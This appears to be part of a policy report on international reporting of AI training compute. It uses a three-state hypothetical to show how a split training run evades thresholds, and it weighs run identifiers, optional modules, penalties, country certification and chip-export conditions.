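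### One training run in three states

State A accepts all five modules, State B accepts all except inspection, and State C accepts only the model declaration. One developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP in each state, or 1.2 × 10^26 in all. The developer starts in A, copies the partly trained model to B to continue, and finishes in C. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s would take about two months to do each state's share.

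In this hypothetical case, all three states require a declaration for training runs above 10^25 FLOP and impose extra duties above 10^26. Each state counts only the computation done on its own territory, whereas existing laws generally cover the whole run.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules accepted | All five | All except inspection | Model declaration only |
| Declared total | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25, or less if the developer counts differently |
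| Chip register | 20,000 H100s, rented for two months | 20,000 H100s, rented for two months | None |
| What the authority can confirm | The figure, as far as current tests allow | That the chips probably did between 2 and 6 × 10^25 | Nothing |
| Did the run cross 10^26? | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| With a shared run identifier | Yes, and it can confirm a third of the total | Yes, and its own third is plausible | Yes, if it trusts every figure |

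The range for State B comes from the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%. A declaration could be far from the true figure and still fall within that range, but State B, unlike State C, can at least reject an absurd one.

Nobody in this case has lied, so A's inspectors could spend months confirming a true declaration and still miss that the run crossed the threshold. If the three governments compared files and noticed the same developer's name, they still couldn't conclude that the files described a single run, because a company might well train three separate models with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each.

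The customer's name might not match the developer's, because a developer can rent chips through subsidiaries or resellers. Governments therefore also need a common way to identify customers. Heim and colleagues describe a US proposal to require cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. A similar requirement in all three states would help, but State C has not accepted any module that would include it.

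### What a run identifier would change

A run identifier would work in this case only if any run that starts from a partly trained model kept that model's identifier. An authority that received all three declarations could then add them up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and see that the run had crossed the threshold. State C would only need to add one field to its form and agree to share the result.

The total would still depend on C's counting rule. Suppose the developer used 2.5 × 10^25 of its FLOP in C to generate private synthetic data. If C's rules don't mention synthetic data, the developer could declare 1.5 × 10^25 there, and the three figures would add up to 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold. A breakdown by activity would solve this without requiring C to change its rules.

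If A's figure is exact but the other two may be off by 30%, as European guidelines allow, the true total could be as low as 9.6 × 10^25. In a case this close, the authorities could reasonably ask for the developer's logs but not accuse it of anything.

A dishonest developer could ask for three identifiers and claim to be training three models. Detection would depend on the order in which the developer used the countries. If training finished in State A, inspectors there could find that it had begun from a partly trained model and ask where that model came from. But if training started in State A, as in this case, they would see what looks like a small but complete run. The developer would therefore begin in the strictest country and finish in the most lenient one.

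The identifier would still be worth having, because splitting the run in this case would otherwise be legal. The developer would have to make a false statement to get the same result, and an employee or a later audit can expose the falsehood.

### The case for letting parties choose

Governments are more willing to join agreements that require little of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts 47 adherents to the OECD's non-binding principles on AI. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, nevertheless uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. A rule for counting training compute could spread in the same way, because a legislature that needs a definition will probably prefer an existing one to writing its own, even if its government has no interest in inspections.

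Starting with a few modules also gives officials time to learn. Belfield (2024) uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Belfield expects AI oversight to grow in similar steps.

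The nuclear example only partly supports voluntary modules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came about a decade after the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded, required member states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards. The stricter rules did not come simply from states growing comfortable with the early ones and volunteering for more. A compute regime that begins with declarations might likewise need a second agreement before it can require inspections.

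A better argument for letting states choose which rules to adopt is that it encourages honesty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments' views of AI's risks and benefits may change faster than their views on most other subjects, so they will want a plausible way out of an agreement. If it leaves them too little freedom, they become more likely to violate it. He is writing about treaties that limit training, but the point also applies to reporting. A state that can openly refuse inspections has less reason to accept them and then obstruct the inspectors. If it does refuse, other governments at least know how far to trust its figures.

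Some reasons for refusing inspection are legitimate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that reporting could undermine its own purpose if sensitive information leaks, and that even a regulator's employee moving to a competing company or another country could do serious damage. That risk alone may lead a government to report its developers' totals but keep foreign inspectors out.

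### What that choice can cost

Developers might move their work to the country that has adopted the fewest modules. Belfield calls this a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. In the three-state case, the developer could do everything in State C if C had 60,000 H100s and about 60 MW of power to spare. New capacity needn't take long to build, since Finke gives about four months as the record for a frontier data centre. No developer is known to have moved to avoid a compute declaration, and the availability of chips and electricity probably matters much more to developers than having to file one. An inspection that might expose trade secrets would be a stronger reason to move than a declaration.

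False assurance seems the more immediate danger. All three states in the case are members and file reports, so participation is 100%, but inspectors can confirm only a third of the declared compute. A minister who hears the participation rate could easily think the regime works better than it does.

Parties may also pick the least burdensome rules, as many states seem to have done with the conventional weapons protocols. But xAI chose the most demanding chapter of the EU's code over the one with the compute form, so designers can't assume that the least burdensome module will be the most popular.

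*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites a study led by Steven Hoffman, which found that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties with enforcement tied to trade and finance were the most likely to succeed. This suggests that a regime with no consequences for noncompliance will achieve little even if everyone joins, though it doesn't show whether opt-outs help or harm. Enforcement is also a poor choice for an optional module, because the states most likely to need it will be the first to decline it.

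On balance, inspection is the most reasonable module to make optional, because uninspected figures are still useful if readers know that nobody has checked them. But a missing identifier or breakdown would also make other states' figures harder to use.

### Missing, wrong and lawfully withheld

A regime with optional parts has to distinguish a state that breaks a rule from one that never accepted it. Treating both alike would either punish states for declining a rule or excuse states that break one they accepted.

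| What happened | Example | Evidence needed | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to file | A developer in State B releases a large model and B sends no declaration | A duty and a missed deadline | A reminder and an offer of help, then a penalty |
| Wrong filing | A developer registers one run as three models | Logs, an inspection or a witness | A correction if the error was honest, a fine and wider checks if it was deliberate |
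| Lawful opt-out | State C keeps no chip register | The list of modules that C accepted | No penalty, but others treat C's declarations as possibly incomplete |

Failure to file is the easiest breach to prove when a model is publicly known. When no model is publicly known, a missing report could mean that the state had nothing to report or that it hid a training run. Requiring states to file a "nothing to report" form would help, because a state that had hidden a run would then have to make a false statement. The form would take a small country a few minutes to complete.

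Penalties for incorrect filings need more care because many of the errors will be honest mistakes. A figure within the permitted error isn't an offence. A larger error may come from misunderstanding the counting rule, especially in the first few years, and heavy fines for such mistakes would encourage companies to report as vaguely as they can. Regulators should reserve serious penalties for developers that altered records or refused to correct a figure.

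A state that has accepted an inspection rule breaches it by turning inspectors away, but a state that never accepted the rule can lawfully refuse them. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, so nobody has to prove what the refusing party was hiding. In nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may go further and presume a substantive violation. That presumption would be too harsh for a reporting regime, where a government might refuse in order to protect an ordinary commercial secret.

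The timing of an opt-out also matters, because State A shouldn't be able to drop the inspection module as soon as inspectors ask a difficult question. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty that limits AI, which is shorter than the notice in roughly 70% of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. In a reporting regime, four months would cover most training runs from start to finish. A simpler safeguard would keep any run that began before the notice open to inspection until the developer has filed its final compute total.

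The agreement should also specify which modules a state may drop. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no provision on withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even a clear clause may not prevent disputes. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although that treaty allows withdrawal.

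National security exemptions are the hardest opt-outs to identify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that such exemptions recur across the countries it examined. It left defence rules out of its count because governments often don't publish them, so an outsider can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. A compute regime would have the same difficulty with military training runs. It could require each state to say whether it excludes any compute for security reasons, even without saying how much, so that other governments would know when a state's total was incomplete.

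Finally, a developer's breach isn't automatically a breach by its government. If a company lies and its government investigates and fines it, the government has done what it promised. The government breaks its own commitment if it ignores or helps conceal the evidence.

### A core, a public list and recognition of filings

A minimum core would be a set of duties that no party could decline. A sensible one would include the model declaration, the run identifier, the breakdown by activity and a statement of any exemptions. It might also include the total number of AI chips in the country, without their locations. If State C reported 25,000 H100s, others could calculate that its chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. The declared 4 × 10^25 FLOP would account for about an eighth of that. Others would then know how much capacity was unaccounted for, but not how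 it had been used.

Each addition to the core may cause some members to leave. If C left because of the chip total, A and B would also lose C's declaration and see only two-thirds of the run. The core will probably be limited to what the most reluctant important state can accept, which is a good reason to keep it short and choose its contents carefully.

A published list of the modules each party has accepted would reduce false assurance. It should state when each acceptance took effect and which edition of the counting rule the party uses. The list would also show developers where to find the fewest checks, but large developers employ lawyers who could find this out anyway, while journalists and small governments often couldn't. A bigger weakness is that the list would work mainly by embarrassing governments, and some don't mind being seen to decline foreign inspections.

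Mutual recognition has a more practical benefit for parties, because it saves their developers from filing twice. The danger is that other countries may treat a lenient regulator's unchecked figures as verified. A possible solution is to recognise filings only for the modules both countries have accepted. State A could also accept State B's declarations as filings but still ask for its own evidence on any training run near the threshold. Aviation has a precedent for conditional recognition. According to Trager and colleagues, China recognises foreign flight crew licences if the rules behind them meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

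### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of firms. It would check whether a country had adopted the international standards in its own law and could reliably enforce them. Domestic regulators would continue to deal with the companies, which would limit how much foreign officials learn about the companies' methods.

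The standards could require licences for developing models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would account for every advanced chip they bought and report customers who trained frontier models. A certificate would therefore cover roughly four of the five modules. Certified countries would enforce the standards by refusing to import AI products whose supply chains involved uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

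In a stronger version, a country must write those restrictions into its own law to get its certificate. Governments often avoid punishing a treaty violator because each would prefer that another government bear the burden. Under these laws, the restrictions would apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to change its law.

Shipping and aviation already work somewhat like this. The International Maritime Organization audits states but has no enforcement powers, while ports can detain or refuse ships from a state that falls short. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country doesn't meet ICAO standards. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. The task force reported that compliance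 with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that its effect on money laundering is hard to assess, so the figures are better evidence of changes in national laws than of a reduction in money laundering.

Certification is harder to enforce for software than for ships or aeroplanes, because software is much harder to stop at a border. Trager and colleagues concede that export controls would have to evolve. They also warn that if a key market left, others might follow and the stronger version of certification could collapse. For compute reporting, the United States is both the country most likely to stay out and the hardest to exclude. Few governments would ban American AI products just because the United States had declined to adopt a reporting standard, and the US government would probably retaliate against any that did.

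A single certificate also works poorly with modules. State B would either be refused a certificate for lacking inspections or receive the same one as State A, which would be misleading. The organisation could instead issue grades, a lower one for countries that only make declarations and a higher one for countries whose declarations inspectors can test. Importers could then ask for the higher grade only where the risk justified it.

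Poorer countries might fail certification because they lack staff rather than because they object to the rules. Trager and colleagues would let these countries ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, though the countries would impose any penalties themselves. In aviation, after an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train its officials, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. The countries with most of the chips would have to fund similar help under a compute regime.

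### Making access to chips conditional

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would pressure countries more directly. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless an international AI agency found that the country followed agreed safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports in a similar way. A country that later complied could buy chips again.

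The proposal has four stages. Members would first give each chip a unique identity and record it in a register, which could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then track who was responsible for each chip and audit the records at random. In the third stage, new chips would have security features such as location checks. Only in the last stage would members withhold chips from countries outside the scheme.

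The threat to cut off chip supplies could work because advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. The supply chain is also concentrated in a few places, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group could apply the rule without waiting for a universal treaty.

Belfield discusses three objections to the agreement. The first is that restrictions encourage smuggling, domestic chip-making and methods that need less compute. The second is that they could create the same resentment as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, and large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might object. The third is that China could see the agreement as hostile. Belfield answers that American export controls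 already restrict China, so an agreement would at least offer a way to loosen them. He wrote this in September 2024, and whether it holds depends on how strict the controls are when an agreement begins.

The agreement would also have the least leverage over the United States, the country whose participation matters most. The United States designs most of the chips, so a threat to withhold them wouldn't persuade it to report, and a reporting regime without its support would have little control over chip exports. Conditional access is therefore a way for the United States and its allies to enforce rules on importers, who could fairly ask why they should accept inspections that the United States had declined.

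Taking away State C's chips because it declined a register would also be a very heavy penalty, and it would make the register compulsory in practice. Belfield mentions a milder tool that would suit a modular regime better. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips communicate with one another, which makes it hard to combine them into a large training cluster. A country that accepted only declarations could buy these limited chips for hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses, while a country that accepted a register and inspections could buy the full versions. Poorer countries would keep access to useful computing, although the arrangement would still exclude them from frontier training.

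Governments can also retaliate without a new institution by withholding their own cooperation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes agreements in which chips help to verify compliance but can't enforce it. A state that breaks the rules or refuses verification can expect the others to retaliate, probably by no longer verifying or complying themselves. The paper acknowledges that this would leave everyone in more danger. Between two powers with similar amounts of compute, the threat of retaliation might keep both reporting. It would work less well against State C. If A and B stopped sending C their declarations, C might stop sending its own, and A and B would again have no way of knowing that the run had crossed the threshold.
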